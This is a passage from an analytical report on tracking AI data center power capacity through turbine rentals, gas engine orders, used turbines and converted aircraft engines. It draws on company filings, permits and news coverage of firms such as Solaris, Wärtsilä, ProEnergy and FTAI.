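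Even a new turbine is hard to follow from the factory to the fleet. Solaris's annual filing lists its purchase commitments in dollars by year, but does not name the manufacturers or give the number of machines. If Solaris bought a turbine from GE Vernova, the purchase would appear as a dollar amount in Solaris's accounts and as one unit in GE Vernova's quarterly total, and an analyst might be unable to match the two.

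Neither set of accounts records later moves. Hunterbrook reports that environmental advocates counted as many as 35 turbines at xAI's first Memphis data center, and that xAI later obtained an air permit for 15. If xAI kept only those 15, up to 20 machines became available for use elsewhere. Moving them would not have changed any manufacturer's order total, and Solaris's revenue-earning capacity would have dipped only while its machines were idle.

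### What the Hatchbo filing discloses

The Hatchbo deal is a useful test because securities rules for listed companies required Solaris to publish the contract, and few rentals will leave a better public record. In its February results, Solaris said it had agreed to supply more than 500 MW to a leading hyperscaler (a company that runs computing on a very large scale), but did not name the customer. The contract identifies it as Hatchbo, LLC, a Delaware company, but Solaris redacted Hatchbo's address.

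Under the contract, Solaris keeps title to the turbines throughout, and Hatchbo only leases them. Solaris is to supply the power to data centers that Hatchbo or its affiliates own or control. Most rental announcements disclose less. Someone tracking turbines who read the contract in February 2026 would have learned, at least ten months before the rental could begin, that a large amount of mobile generation was going to data centers.

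The end user is less clear. In another filing, Solaris describes Hatchbo as an affiliate of an investment-grade global technology company that is a leader in AI computing, a description that fits only a handful of companies. Hunterbrook examined all 78 companies in a corporate database that list the same officer as Hatchbo and found that six, including Hatchbo, had links to data centers. Of the other five, four were confirmed fronts for Meta, and one had given an address at Meta's headquarters in a Nevada filing.

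This is good circumstantial evidence, but not proof. The officer works for a corporate registration firm, and such firms serve many clients. Hunterbrook notes that nothing confirms Meta's involvement. A monitor could reasonably record Meta as the probable user and keep looking for a permit, a land purchase or a statement from the company.

The largest gap is the turbines' location. Solaris redacted the area where it will store them and the first two clauses on how Hatchbo can deploy them. Hunterbrook found that Hatchbo registered to do business in Arkansas in February 2026, but the state's environment department told Hunterbrook that Hatchbo did not appear to have applied for a data center permit. The registration is a reason to watch Arkansas, though Hatchbo could also register in other states.

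Removing the redactions might not reveal a site, because Hatchbo may not have chosen one when it signed. Under the contract, Solaris stores the turbines until Hatchbo asks for them, one or more at a time, so a single disclosure at signing could not have settled where they would run. Solaris will know as soon as Hatchbo decides, because it transports the turbines to the site and Hatchbo needs Solaris's written consent to move them afterwards. The rental company is therefore the best source for their current location.

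Storage also complicates capacity counts. Hatchbo's rent for each turbine starts when it accepts the machine at the storage site, but no earlier than January 2027. If Solaris included stored turbines in its capacity earning revenue, the figure would cover machines that were producing no power.

In the second quarter of 2026, the two companies expanded the deal to a complete 660 MW power plant with batteries, which Solaris will deliver and operate, according to The Energy Mag's *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Reports $219 Million Revenue for Q2 2026* (2026). This looks like the power contract they had agreed to negotiate, and signing that contract would automatically end the rental agreement. If so, an analyst relying on the February filing would now have the wrong capacity and expired terms. The article does not name the site or Hatchbo's parent company.

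### Whether scarcity closes the channel

Rentals may not hide much future AI capacity, mainly because few turbines remain to rent. Customers are keeping them for longer. Hatchbo's original term was ten years with an option for five more, and the new agreement can last up to 18 years. Another customer, an energy company, increased its order from 60 to about 80 MW and extended its contract from four years to six. In November, Solaris announced its longest contract so far, for about 900 MW over 15 years with an option for another 15.

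Rental companies that buy turbines from manufacturers join the same queues as other buyers, and order tracking can detect these purchases even if it cannot identify the eventual users. Companies that buy used turbines compete for a limited supply. A newcomer therefore cannot expect a rental company to provide several hundred megawatts on short notice.

The published figures support this for Solaris. Its known long contracts in the summer of 2026 were:

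- Stateline: about 900 MW
- Hatchbo, after the expansion: 660 MW
- a contract announced with its first-quarter results: 600 MW
- the energy company: about 80 MW

These add up to 2,240 MW. The first three come to 2,160 MW, which is consistent with the figure of more than 2 GW for three technology companies. Subtracting 2,240 MW from the 3,100 MW that Solaris owned or had on order leaves 860 MW, if the fleet total includes all of Stateline. Some of that was probably working under contracts that Solaris had not described separately, so 860 MW is an upper limit on the uncontracted capacity.

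The new 900 MW contract raised the total to 3,140 MW, slightly more than the whole fleet as of spring. Unless Solaris has ordered more equipment since then, it has almost nothing left to offer a new customer. Its executives had told investors in February that they were in advanced talks over far more capacity than they had available.

APR's uncommitted capacity is harder to judge. In January, APR presented the eight additional turbines as a way to meet immediate demand, which suggests that some or all of their 250 MW or more was still available then. APR has had most of a year since to find customers. A rough estimate for the two fleets at the end of 2026 is therefore between zero and about 250 MW uncommitted, nearly all of it at APR. The estimate would be too low if APR had other turbines available or Solaris had bought more.

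That is very little for an industry planning sites of several gigawatts, but it could be enough for a site that a regulator would want to know about. At 1.3 kW per chip, 250 MW would supply about 190,000 H100s. A tenth of that would supply about 19,000, nearly twice as many as in the 10,000-chip site that Koopmanschap and Barten considered.

The price of renting turbines is unlikely to deter a determined customer. Solaris's power business earned $103.6 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 from an average of 780 MW, or about $44 per kW per month. At 1.3 kW per H100 chip, that is about $58 per chip per month. Newkirk and colleagues value the chip's computing at $2.40 an hour, or about $1,750 a month. The rental charge is only about 3 percent of that, although the customer may also have to pay for fuel.

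By the same arithmetic, even a long contract may not keep a turbine where it is. Under the February agreement, Hatchbo could give up some of its turbines on 30 days' notice by paying half of the remaining rent. If it gave up 100 MW with nine years left, and its rent matched Solaris's average revenue, it would owe about $240 million. A company with 77,000 idle H100s could earn that much in less than two months by running them, so it could afford to reimburse Hatchbo and take over the turbines. The 2026 expansion may have changed these terms, and the original contract set a minimum number of turbines for a partial termination.

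Turbines also return to the market when contracts end. APR markets its machines partly as a way to keep projects on schedule while customers wait for permanent infrastructure, and those customers need the turbines less once it is in place. If APR's contracts lasted two years on average, about 550 MW of its fleet would come up for renewal or reassignment each year, even if none of it were idle on a given day. The capacity uncommitted at any one time can therefore understate how much moves between customers.

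Long contracts may make moves harder to see. When a turbine goes to a new customer, the rental company must sign a new agreement and may announce it. Solaris's 900 MW contract is not tied to any site, and Zartler told investors that customers with operations in many places can move equipment to the most favorable ones. The customer could run the turbines at one data center in 2028 and at another in 2031 under the same agreement, and Solaris's capacity and contract totals would not change.

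## Reciprocating engines from rental companies and dealers

In September 2026, Kodiak Gas Services (2026) agreed to supply 76 MW to a data center in West Texas for six years, using about 40 gas engines of roughly 1.9 MW each. Kodiak, whose main business is running gas compressors for the oil and gas industry, expected to start installing the engines before the end of the year. Its chief executive said the project suited the company's "available power fleet", which suggests Kodiak already owned the engines or had ordered them.

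At 1.3 kW per chip, 76 MW could power about 58,000 H100s. The data center's operator has a contract with a hyperscaler, and a designer of graphics chips guarantees the lease, so the site is very probably for AI. Kodiak did not name any of the three companies. An analyst searching for a new engine order linked to the site would probably have found nothing.

### Why small engines are harder to follow

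Engines are smaller than turbines and far more numerous. Burke (2017), in *41st power generation order survey*, reported that manufacturers took orders for 25,387 engines for power generation in 2016, compared with 581 gas turbines. The engines averaged 1.4 MW and the turbines 79 MW. About 87 percent of the engines were between 0.5 and 2 MW, small enough for a dealer to keep in stock.

Most of the engines also had ordinary uses. About 59 percent were for standby service, mainly emergency backup power. A hospital and a data center can buy the same standby model from the same dealer. A 2025 Texas law requires new or expanded sites that draw 75 MW or more from the grid to be ready to cut their demand or start their own generators in an emergency. As more large customers install engines to comply, an engine order will become a weaker sign of AI.

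Gas engines that run continuously are a better clue, but oil and gas companies use those too. A Barclays analyst quoted by S&P Global (Good, 2026) says that oilfield service companies can move engines and small turbines directly from drilling areas such as the Permian Basin to data centers elsewhere in Texas. No manufacturer receives an order when that happens. A Jefferies analyst told Good that these companies don't have to change their business model, because data centers use the same equipment and pay more for it over a longer period.

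The shortage is also drawing in less familiar manufacturers. Waits for backup generators from Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce can reach 107 weeks, according to Hunterbrook Media's *Buried in Stargate’s Permits*. Generac, an American company best known for household generators, delivers some of its data center models in about 30 weeks. It builds them around engines from Baudouin, a French brand owned by the Chinese group Weichai.

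### From the engine factory to the site

An engine needs an alternator to produce electricity. A generator packager joins the two, adds controls and a cooling system, and sells the result as a generator set. Some engine manufacturers package their own sets, while Baudouin's American business relies largely on other companies to do it. The set may then pass through a dealer and a rental company before it reaches a site. The table shows the route of an engine that passes through a packager, a dealer and a rental company.

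| Company | Serial number | Buyer or user | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine manufacturer | Assigns the engine's number | Knows the packager | Knows the packager's factory |
| Packager | Records the engine's number and assigns one to the set | Knows the dealer | Knows the delivery address |
| Dealer | Has both numbers | Knows the rental company | Knows the rental company's yard |
| Rental company | Has both numbers | Knows each customer, though not always the end user | Knows each site |
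| Site operator | Can read both numbers on the machine | Knows who uses the power | Knows the exact position |

The manufacturer has the best record of an engine's identity, but its record of how the engine is used is the poorest in the supply chain. The rental company is the first in that chain that can connect a serial number to the site where the engine runs, and it has to keep that record current to bill customers and maintain its machines. Aggreko, a large British rental company, also offers remote monitoring (Aggreko, 2026).

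A manufacturer can learn an engine's location later if the owner orders parts or pays for maintenance. But this covers only part of a fleet, even for very large engines. Wärtsilä has service agreements for about 35 percent of its operating installed base (Wärtsilä, 2026). Smaller engines are probably harder for manufacturers to track, because independent workshops can maintain many of them.

Each sale can also be a separate order. If the dealer buys a generator for stock in March and sells it to a rental company in August, an analyst who adds the packager's orders to the dealer's sales will count the generator twice.

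### Large engines ordered from the manufacturer

The largest engines are much easier to track. Wärtsilä, a Finnish manufacturer, sells them directly to power companies and developers in orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it announces many of the sales. Three from the first four months of 2026 were:

- January: 24 engines, 429 MW, for an American utility supplying a data center
- April 16: 40 engines, 412 MW, for an off-grid data center in Ohio
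- April 23: 42 engines, 790 MW, for an off-grid data center in Texas

Salkunrakentaja's *Wärtsilä ratsastaa datakeskusbuumin aallonharjalla* (2026) reports the January order. After the Texas order, Wärtsilä (2026) put its total sales for American data centers at more than 2.4 GW. It then won a €292 million order from Liberty Energy of Denver, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Wärtsilä toimittaa 300 miljoonan euron moottorit Yhdysvaltoihin*. If we assume Liberty paid about €500 per kW, the order would add almost 600 MW and bring the total to roughly 3 GW.

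These announcements are good evidence of the engine model, the number of units and usually the state. They also come well in advance. Wärtsilä expects to deliver the Texas engines in 2028, and the plant should be fully operational in late 2029. But Wärtsilä did not name the customer in any of the three orders listed above. Liberty is named, though it will supply power to data centers that other companies use.

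Very large orders for small engines can become public too. RER's *American Intelligence & Power, Caterpillar and Boyd CAT to Deploy Two Gigawatts* (2026) reports that American Intelligence & Power, a developer, ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar generator sets for its Monarch campus, with deliveries from September 2026 to August 2027. Boyd CAT, a Caterpillar dealer, joined the announcement. Modern Power Systems' *Caterpillar to supply 2 GW to AIP’s Monarch campus* identifies the model as the G3516. If each set produces 2.5 MW, the order covers 800 sets. The developer had a reason to publicize the order because it still needs data center customers for the campus.

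Announcements of smaller engines are often less complete. Cummins agreed to supply gas generator sets to Circe Energy for its data center campuses, including one in West Texas. Power Progress' *Cummins NG gen-sets to power West Texas data centers* (2026) gives the two models, their ratings of 1 to 2 MW and a delivery period of 2026 to 2030, but not the number of units or the total capacity. An analyst can record the manufacturer, buyer and region, but cannot tell whether the deal covers 20 MW or 500 MW.

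### Companies that rent engines or sell their power

Aggreko's North American range in 2026 includes gas generators of 210 to 1,500 kW and diesel generators of 25 to 1,200 kW. It lists data centers, mines, and oil and gas sites among its intended customers. A 13 MW site would need nine of the largest gas model or 62 of the smallest. Besides these published sizes, a monitor would need to know how many units are in the fleet and where they are.

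VoltaGrid, the Texas company that is to supply Oracle, works on a much larger scale. Texas regulators have approved a 2.6 GW plant that it will build with Jenbacher engines near Abilene for Vantage Data Centers, according to Bryce's *AI Goes To TX*. The plant would need almost 800 engines if each were a 3.3 MW Jenbacher J620. VoltaGrid has also agreed to work with Halliburton, an oilfield services company, on supplying data centers worldwide. In February 2026 it was considering a public listing or a sale, according to Bloomberg's *VoltaGrid Weighing Public Listing or Sale, Riding the AI Wave* (2026). A listing would help monitors because VoltaGrid would then be subject to the disclosure rules that required Solaris to publish its contract with Hatchbo.

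ProPetro, an already listed oilfield services company, shows how much a monitor can learn from such disclosures. Its power division, PROPWR, increased its contracted capacity from about 240 to 350 MW by mid-2026, according to ProPetro (2026). The additional 110 MW went to an oil and gas producer and an industrial customer, with none for data centers.

A later agreement for about 230 MW with Targa Resources, a natural gas company, raised the total to about 510 MW, according to Zacks Equity Research's *Why Is ProPetro (PUMP) Down 18.3% Since Last Earnings Report?*. Adding 230 MW to the earlier total of 350 MW gives 580 MW, so either the earlier total already included part of the Targa agreement, or some other contract ended or shrank.

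PROPWR does supply at least one data center. ProPetro's *PROPWR Signs Long-Term 60 Megawatt Power Contract for Hyperscaler Data Center* (2025) gives the location only as the Midwest and does not name the hyperscaler. If this 60 MW contract is the division's only one for a data center, data centers account for about 12 percent of its 510 MW, and counting everything PROPWR rents as AI power would overstate the figure about eightfold.

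That could change quickly, because PROPWR has announced no customer for about 2.1 GW of the roughly 2.6 GW of generating equipment it has secured, which includes more than 1 GW of Caterpillar's 10 MW engines. Kodiak has committed only about half of its power fleet to long contracts, and it plans to expand to 2 GW by 2030. The two turbine rental fleets, by contrast, had at most about 250 MW uncommitted at the end of 2026. Much of PROPWR's equipment may still be on order, and the company is negotiating data center projects of several hundred megawatts. But a new AI site could still get power more easily from engines than from turbines without placing its own order.

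An engine may also switch from main power to backup. ERock, which assembles its own gas generators, will supply the first phase of a campus near Midland, Texas, with 486 MW of demand. ERock included some of the generators in its backlog before it announced the site, so outsiders could see the orders without knowing where the machines would go. The generators are to power the campus at first and become backup if it connects to the grid, which Vistra, one of the campus's developers, says could happen as early as 2029. The installed capacity would then stay the same but no longer indicate how much power the chips were using. Vistra describes the customer only as "a leading frontier AI lab".

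### What engine order surveys cover

The survey Burke reported was the best public attempt to count engine orders. The trade magazine Diesel & Gas Turbine Worldwide asked manufacturers each year for their orders of engines rated 500 kW or more, then published totals by size, fuel, type of service and region. The smaller half of Aggreko's range would have fallen below that threshold.

Participation was voluntary. Nine engine manufacturers are listed for 2016, including Caterpillar, Cummins, Rolls-Royce and Wärtsilä, but not Baudouin. Some companies told the magazine that they could not gather the data. Those that did answer gave a region for every engine and the type of service for all but 78 of the 25,387 units.

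For monitoring, the survey's design is a bigger limitation than its blanks. It located US orders no more precisely than North America, including Canada, and gave no buyers, sites or serial numbers. It counted orders from manufacturers, so it would not have included rentals or resales. Even a complete edition could have shown only how many engines of a given size had been ordered for the continent.

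*Diesel & Gas Turbine Worldwide* reissued its *2018 Power Generation Order Survey* (2018) to correct errors in the type-of-service figures. An analyst would use these figures to separate backup engines from those that run all day.

The Diesel & Gas Turbine Worldwide survey appears to have stopped, though it is unclear whether the magazine formally ended it. The latest edition that is easy to find, *The 43rd Annual Power Generation Order Survey* (2020), predates the boom in data center power. A new edition would help measure the market, especially if it included the packagers that now supply data centers.

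### Whether a data center's order would stand out

If a site buys 1.5 MW generator sets, the size of Aggreko's largest gas unit, it needs nine to supply 13 MW and 87 to supply 130 MW, with no spares. The table compares those orders with the 2016 survey's figures for engines between 1 and 2 MW. Dealers do not normally publish their unit sales, so the last row assumes a dealer that sells 5 percent of the North American total, or about 70 units a year.

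| Comparison | 9 units (13 MW) | 87 units (130 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| All North American orders (1,399) | 0.6% | 6% |
| Gas-fueled orders worldwide (1,372) | 0.7% | 6% |
| One dealer's annual sales (70, assumed) | 13% | 124% |

The smaller order would be too small to notice in any market total. It would equal about seven weeks of the dealer's sales, which the dealer would consider good business but not unusual. The larger order would exceed the dealer's sales for a whole year, so everyone in the office would know about it. But it would be only 6 percent of the continent's orders, and an analyst without access to the dealer's books could easily mistake it for ordinary growth.

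Comparing these orders with 2016 totals probably makes them look more conspicuous than they would today, because the market has grown. The Monarch order alone, if it covers 800 sets of 2.5 MW, equals 73 percent of North American orders for engines between 2 and 3.5 MW in 2016. Among larger engines, customers worldwide ordered only 141 between 15 and 20 MW that year, 12 of them in North America, while Wärtsilä's Texas order was for 42.

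Size alone would not identify an AI site. PROPWR's two new customers in mid-2026 averaged 55 MW, or 37 sets of 1.5 MW, and neither was a data center. Its agreement with Targa was larger than the 130 MW site in the example. A rule that flagged only large sales would produce many false alarms in places such as West Texas, so dealers would also have to report where the generators were going and who would use the power.

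### The Baudouin engines at Abilene

Hunterbrook found one such destination by reading the January 2026 air permit for the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe is building for OpenAI and Oracle. The permit covers 62 emergency generators totaling about 170 MW. Thirty-four are Caterpillar units. The other 28, numbered GEN-35 to GEN-62, are listed under Baudouin's name at 2.8 MW each, or about 78 MW together.

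Sales data would not have led anyone to the generators at Abilene. Generac had reported a $400 million backlog for data center generators, mostly from developers and companies that lease out data center space, but that total can't be used to link any generator to the site. Shipping records showed a sharp rise in Weichai's deliveries to the United States, but these included engines and spare parts and no complete generator sets for data centers, so they pointed to the packagers' suppliers rather than the final customer.

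The permit did not identify the company that had packaged the engines. Hunterbrook could identify only two companies that supply Baudouin-powered sets to American data centers, Generac and the smaller Mexican manufacturer IGSA Power. When its reporters called IGSA, one employee recognized Crusoe's name and connected an order with "Abilene DC3, DC4, DC8", labels that resemble the permit holder's name, Abilene DC 1, LLC. Another employee referred them to a company called Network Environments, which may be an intermediary.

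IGSA is therefore the most likely supplier of at least some of the units, although Hunterbrook's article focuses mostly on Generac. The article predicts that Generac will dominate future sales of Baudouin-powered sets, but this prediction deserves some caution because Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund had bet on Generac's shares rising. The findings about the 28 engines are much stronger, since anyone can check them against the permit.

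The reporters also started from a seller and looked for the site. IGSA had posted photographs of generators at an unnamed data center in Texas. Hunterbrook compared the trees, concrete pads and walls with images of more than 20 new data centers in the state, and matched the photographs to a Serverfarm site in Houston. This identified the supplier and location without a sales record, but only because IGSA chose to publish the photographs.

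The Abilene engines are for emergencies, so they are of little use for estimating how much computing the site can do. Good reports that ten aeroderivative turbines of 30 MW each were supplying the campus's main on-site power.

The areas marked for the generators were empty when Hunterbrook flew a drone over the campus on February 19, so the permit was not proof that the engines had arrived. It gave early warning of their model, quantity, location and intended use, but not their serial numbers. After delivery, an investigator would still need the plates on the machines or the packager's records to identify the 28 individual engines.

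## Used turbines and converted aircraft engines

Two used 14.5 MW turbines made by Solar Turbines recently sold for $12.5 million, according to Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*. Dan Poole, whose company ReflowX connects buyers with turbine owners, described the sale but did not name the buyer. At 1.3 kW per chip, the two turbines could power about 22,000 H100s. Solar Turbines would have recorded the order when the machines were new, probably under the first owner's name.

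Reuters spoke to more than a dozen brokers, service companies and suppliers for its November 2026 article and found no reliable estimate of how much the secondary market contributes to global turbine supply, which is worth about $25 billion a year. Even a small share would matter to a monitor. If used turbines accounted for 1 percent of that value and sold for $1.5 million per MW, sales would total about 170 MW a year, enough to power roughly 130,000 H100s.

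### How a used turbine changes hands

USP&E, a dealer that also builds and runs power plants, says it owns its inventory. Its stock list, *New and Used Gas Turbine Generators for Sale*, lists manufacturers, banks, independent power producers and other owners as sources. ReflowX only connects buyers and sellers, and Origin Partners buys power equipment on behalf of data center developers. A dealer that takes ownership should have records of its sellers and buyers, while a broker may have little more than its correspondence and an invoice for its fee.

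A turbine can also change owners without moving. In April 2026, ProEnergy, a Missouri company that builds and services gas turbines, closed a deal to sell two power stations, Braes Bayou and Brotman. Elon Musk has bought the rental company APR Energy for $1 billion, according to ServerNews' *Старые, неэкологичные авиадвигатели всё более востребованы для электропитания ИИ ЦОД в США*. He acquired its fleet without ordering a turbine, and paid about $0.9 million per MW if APR still had the 1.1 GW it reported in January. Any uncommitted machines at APR may now go to xAI, Musk's AI company, instead of to other customers.

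Before paying for a used turbine, a buyer needs to know how long it has run, how often it has started and what repairs it has had. Workshops can find out some of this by taking the machine apart. ProEnergy (2026) says its engineers report on the condition of every part, repair what they can by welding, heat treatment and new coatings, and replace the rest with newly made parts. They then run the engine at full speed and full load. ProEnergy completed one major repair for an electric utility in 65 days.

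Moving a used turbine abroad can be difficult because American equipment runs at 60 hertz (Hz) and much of the world uses 50 Hz. USP&E's 30 listings total about 3,500 MW, but 26 are for 50 Hz and only three, totaling 83 MW, are marked as suitable for 60 Hz. Many smaller turbines drive their generators through a gearbox, which a workshop can change, but the largest usually connect directly and are much harder to adapt. A worldwide count of used turbines would therefore greatly overstate the supply for data centers in the United States.

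The same list shows how little a public advertisement establishes. It gives a model and output for every listing and a year of manufacture for most, but it omits manufacturers' serial numbers and present locations, and the stock numbers are the dealer's own. Some listings cover several machines. One offers 41.8 MW of Solar Titan 130s, which must mean about three turbines, since another listing puts a single Titan 130 at 15 MW. USP&E claims that hyperscalers already use its turbines, but does not name any of these companies.

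The sale of a used turbine doesn't by itself point to AI either. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, told Reuters that prices for used and refurbished equipment had risen significantly over two years. Jim Matheson, who leads the national association of electric cooperatives, said its members were considering refurbished turbines too. The set of turbines installed at a data center may be more distinctive. Scott Schreeg of SVI Bremco, an equipment supplier, said developers sometimes install more than 100 small turbines at one site and mix models and brands. Such a mix is a reason to suspect that some of the turbines came from the secondary market.

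### Why quoted prices disagree

The table compares prices from Reuters with the asking prices on USP&E's list. The per-megawatt figures for the Solar turbines and for USP&E are the price divided by the output.

| Equipment | Price per MW | Who gave the price |
|---|---|---|
| New turbines | $2 million to $2.5 million | Aurora Energy Research |
| Used turbines, well maintained | $1.5 million to $1.7 million | Origin Partners |
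| Refurbished turbines | about $1.3 million | Origin Partners |
| Two 14.5 MW Solar turbines, new | about $1.2 million | ReflowX |
| Two 14.5 MW Solar turbines, used | about $430,000 | ReflowX |
| Eleven priced listings, used or unused | $35,000 to $681,000 | USP&E |

At Origin Partners' prices, a well-maintained used turbine costs 60 to 85 percent as much as a new one. The used Solar pair cost only 36 percent of the $35 million that Poole gave for new ones. Even new Solar turbines would cost less per megawatt than refurbished machines from Origin Partners. Smaller units can sell at a bigger discount, but that does not explain this difference.

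The prices probably cover different equipment. One seller may quote for only a turbine and generator, and another for a package that includes transformers, switchgear, emission controls and perhaps installation. The machines also differ. In Origin Partners' figures, refurbished turbines are cheaper than well-maintained used ones, even though an overhaul should add value. This is most likely because the refurbished turbines are older, while a recent turbine with few running hours may not need an overhaul.

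USP&E's prices vary even more. It asks about $74,000 per MW for GE turbines from 1974 and $681,000 per MW for a Siemens model from 2011. An unused 500 MW GE package from 2011 is on offer for $143.75 million, or $287,500 per MW, about a seventh of the lowest price for new equipment. The package runs at 50 Hz, so few American developers would want it. These are asking prices, and some of the listings may be old.

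A monitor therefore shouldn't convert a reported purchase price directly into megawatts. A developer that spent $100 million on used turbines might have bought 59 MW at Origin Partners' highest price per megawatt, or 232 MW at the Solar pair's.

As with rentals, price is unlikely to limit demand much. Renting out the 22,000 H100s that the Solar pair could power would earn back the $12.5 million in about ten days, at the chip rental price Newkirk and colleagues use. Poole said new turbines would take five years to arrive.

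### Turning an aircraft engine into a generator

Analysts who leave out converted aircraft engines undercount generating capacity, because those engines were originally ordered for aviation and never appeared in turbine orders. Used turbines were already counted when they were first ordered as power equipment, so adding their resales to new orders counts some machines twice.

ProEnergy's PE6000 starts with the CF6-80C2, a GE engine found on aircraft including the Boeing 747. In flight, the engine's job is to produce thrust, mostly by turning the large fan at the front. A generator needs a turning shaft instead. Critchley (2025), in *Can Repurposed Jet Engines Solve AI Data Center Power Problems?*, and ServerNews describe the main steps:

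1. The workshop removes the front fan and keeps the core, where the engine compresses air, burns fuel and extracts enough energy to keep the compressor turning.
2. Technicians take the core apart, then clean and inspect thousands of components and repair or replace them.
3. They extend the turbine section so that the hot gas turns a shaft instead of pushing an aircraft forward.
4. They fit new fuel nozzles for natural gas and a combustor that produces less nitrogen oxide.
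5. They mount the engine on a steel frame and connect its shaft to an electric generator.

ProEnergy mainly reuses the core of a retired engine, and adds some new components to it. ProEnergy's *The Engine of Our Ingenuity* says the company makes blades for three stages of the high-pressure compressor, and that it or selected partners make the aeroderivative parts. A complete two-turbine block also needs generators, cooling, electrical systems and exhaust-cleaning equipment.

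GE Vernova's LM6000 turbine uses the same type of core and produces up to 58 MW. ProEnergy launched the PE6000 at 48 MW and now rates it at 50.2 MW. ProEnergy's *PE6000* says the engine and its parts are interchangeable with the LM6000's. This helps owners with repairs but complicates identification, because an LM6000 package could contain an engine from either company. ProEnergy also lent a PE6000 engine to the utility whose own engine was being repaired. A monitor who identified that generator only by its engine's serial number would have had the wrong entry once the engines were swapped.

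The PE6000 has a longer record in occasional service than in continuous service. ProEnergy's first conversion, a joint project with the German utility RWE, had run for 8,000 hours over more than 180 starts when ProEnergy launched the PE6000. A turbine powering a data center around the clock would run for 8,760 hours in a year. The first PE6000 in commercial use, in Houston, had run for 750 hours over more than 100 starts, an average of about seven hours per start. ProEnergy now claims 99 percent start reliability, which is useful for a plant that covers peaks in demand but is little evidence of how well the turbine would run for months without stopping.

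### Converted engines at data centers

In April 2026, ProEnergy (2026) announced a contract to supply 13 PE6000 generator sets of 50 MW each to Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus. The sets total 650 MW, which could power about 500,000 H100s. A longer version of the announcement says delivery is due in summer 2027. Both versions identify the buyer and the generator model, but neither identifies the data centers or their end users.

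Crusoe had already ordered 29 new LM2500XPRESS units, about 1 GW in total, from GE Vernova. GasTurbineHub's *From Boneyard to Baseload* (2026) reports that Crusoe also ordered 29 turbines, totaling 1.21 GW, from Boom Supersonic, a company developing supersonic airliners. Boom's turbines are new machines that use technology from its aircraft engine, so they are not conversions. An analyst who followed only GE Vernova's order book would see about a third of the roughly 2.9 GW in the three orders. An analyst could also easily mistake the two 29-unit orders for the same deal.

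Public records revealed converted aircraft engines at xAI's site in Mississippi without any announcement from the manufacturer. Mathur's *US AI data centres turn to retired jet engines* reports that The New York Times identified eight of them from state filings and satellite images. Their permits allow them to emit carbon monoxide at twice the rate allowed for the site's other turbines, so readers can use the permits to tell the two apart. TechRadar's *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines* identifies them as ProEnergy units of up to 50 MW that supply Colossus 2.

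Eight ProEnergy units could produce up to 400 MW. If Cleanview included them in its count of mobile turbines at xAI's sites, they could explain most of the roughly 500 MW that Solaris's own fleet could not have supplied. Cleanview may have left them out, because ProEnergy's generator sets are not usually trailer-mounted.

The published sales may also overlap. By November 2025, ProEnergy had sold 21 turbines to two data center projects, according to Critchley. Crusoe's 13 turbines and xAI's eight also add up to 21. If these are the same machines, an analyst who added all three figures would count 42 turbines instead of 21 and overstate capacity by about 1 GW. The match could be a coincidence, though. The US Energy Information Administration's *Air power* (2026) reported in January that data centers in Texas had recently deployed 48 MW converted engines. Those engines don't match xAI's site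 in Mississippi or a Crusoe order due in 2027.

FTAI Aviation, which owns and repairs aircraft engines, is developing a smaller conversion called the Mod-1. It uses the CFM56, which is common on the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, and produces up to 25 MW. At launch, FTAI Aviation (2025) said it owned more than 1,000 of these engines and expected to be able to deliver over 100 converted units a year. By October 2026, the Mod-1 had passed its main technical tests, and customers had contracted for more than 100 units for 2027 and 2028, according to Boursorama's *FTAI : entre résultats contrastés et rachats d'actions doublés, le marché va trancher* (2026). Those contracts total about 2.5 GW, but the Mod-1 has no public record of long service at a customer's site.

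The largest known order came through J&F Power Systems, FTAI's joint venture with Jereh Group, a Chinese equipment maker. FTAI Aviation's *FTAI Announces $1.465 Billion Gas Turbine Generator Set Order* (2026) describes the customer only as a leading international cloud service provider. It gives the price and a final delivery date of November 2027, but not the number of units or the country where they will run. The order would cover about 590 to 730 MW (23 to 29 units) at Aurora's prices for new turbines, or about 1,130 MW (45 units) at Origin Partners' price for refurbished ones.

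J&F will know more than it has published. The customer pays in stages until the equipment is running on site, and the final price rises or falls with the equipment's measured performance, so J&F or a contractor will have to test each batch where it is first installed. But the turbines are mobile, and the customer could move them later.

FTAI's purchases of old aircraft offer an earlier but weaker clue. In February 2026, it bought seven twin-engine Airbus jets from Air France, partly to supply engines and engine parts for its power business (FTAI Aviation, 2026). The 14 engines could provide 350 MW if FTAI converted them all, but it will probably use many of them for airline customers instead. A search of turbine orders would miss this purchase, and a search of aircraft sales would find it but not show how many engines were going to data centers.

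### Whether order databases count converted engines

GE Vernova's order totals leave out Crusoe's PE6000s, so most analysts probably first learned of them from ProEnergy's announcement. The LM2500XPRESS units were easier to spot. Crusoe ordered them in two batches, ten in December 2024 and 19 in June 2025, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova Delivers 29 LM2500XPRESS Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Packages*. GE Vernova (2025) did not announce the deal until July 2025, but an analyst following its quarterly aeroderivative orders could have noticed an increase before then.

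It is less clear whether commercial databases such as McCoy Power Reports include conversions. ProEnergy now describes itself as a manufacturer of aeroderivative turbines, so it could report its sales as other manufacturers do, but it is unclear whether ProEnergy and FTAI do so. Analysts should ask McCoy whether its totals include conversions and, if so, whether it labels them. A PE6000 entered as an ordinary new aeroderivative would make factory output look higher than it is.

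Slot reservations also miss converted aircraft engines. GasTurbineHub points out that conversions depend on engine retirements and workshop capacity, not on factory slots at the established turbine manufacturers, so the supply can grow without changing any published queue.

Orders for electric generators may be a better source, because a converted engine needs a generator whatever its history. Boom Supersonic's *Baker Hughes Secures 1.21 Gigawatt Generator Order* says Boom has placed firm orders for 31 generators, totaling 1.3 GW, for delivery from mid-2026 to 2028. Boom builds its turbines new, but a company converting old engines might also have to buy generators. Generator makers could then reveal the planned capacity even if no turbine database includes it. They would usually know which company is converting the engines, but not which data center will use them.

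Published totals for converted engines may also overstate the capacity that came from retired aircraft. Critchley reported in November 2025 that ProEnergy had built 75 PE6000 packages and had another 52 in assembly or on order. At 48 MW each, the 127 packages would provide about 6.1 GW. But ProEnergy had made only two PE6000 engines when it launched the product, with six more to follow for validation. Some of the 75 packages may therefore contain LM6000 engines, which are interchangeable with the PE6000 but do not come from retired aircraft.

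### Retired engines and usable supply

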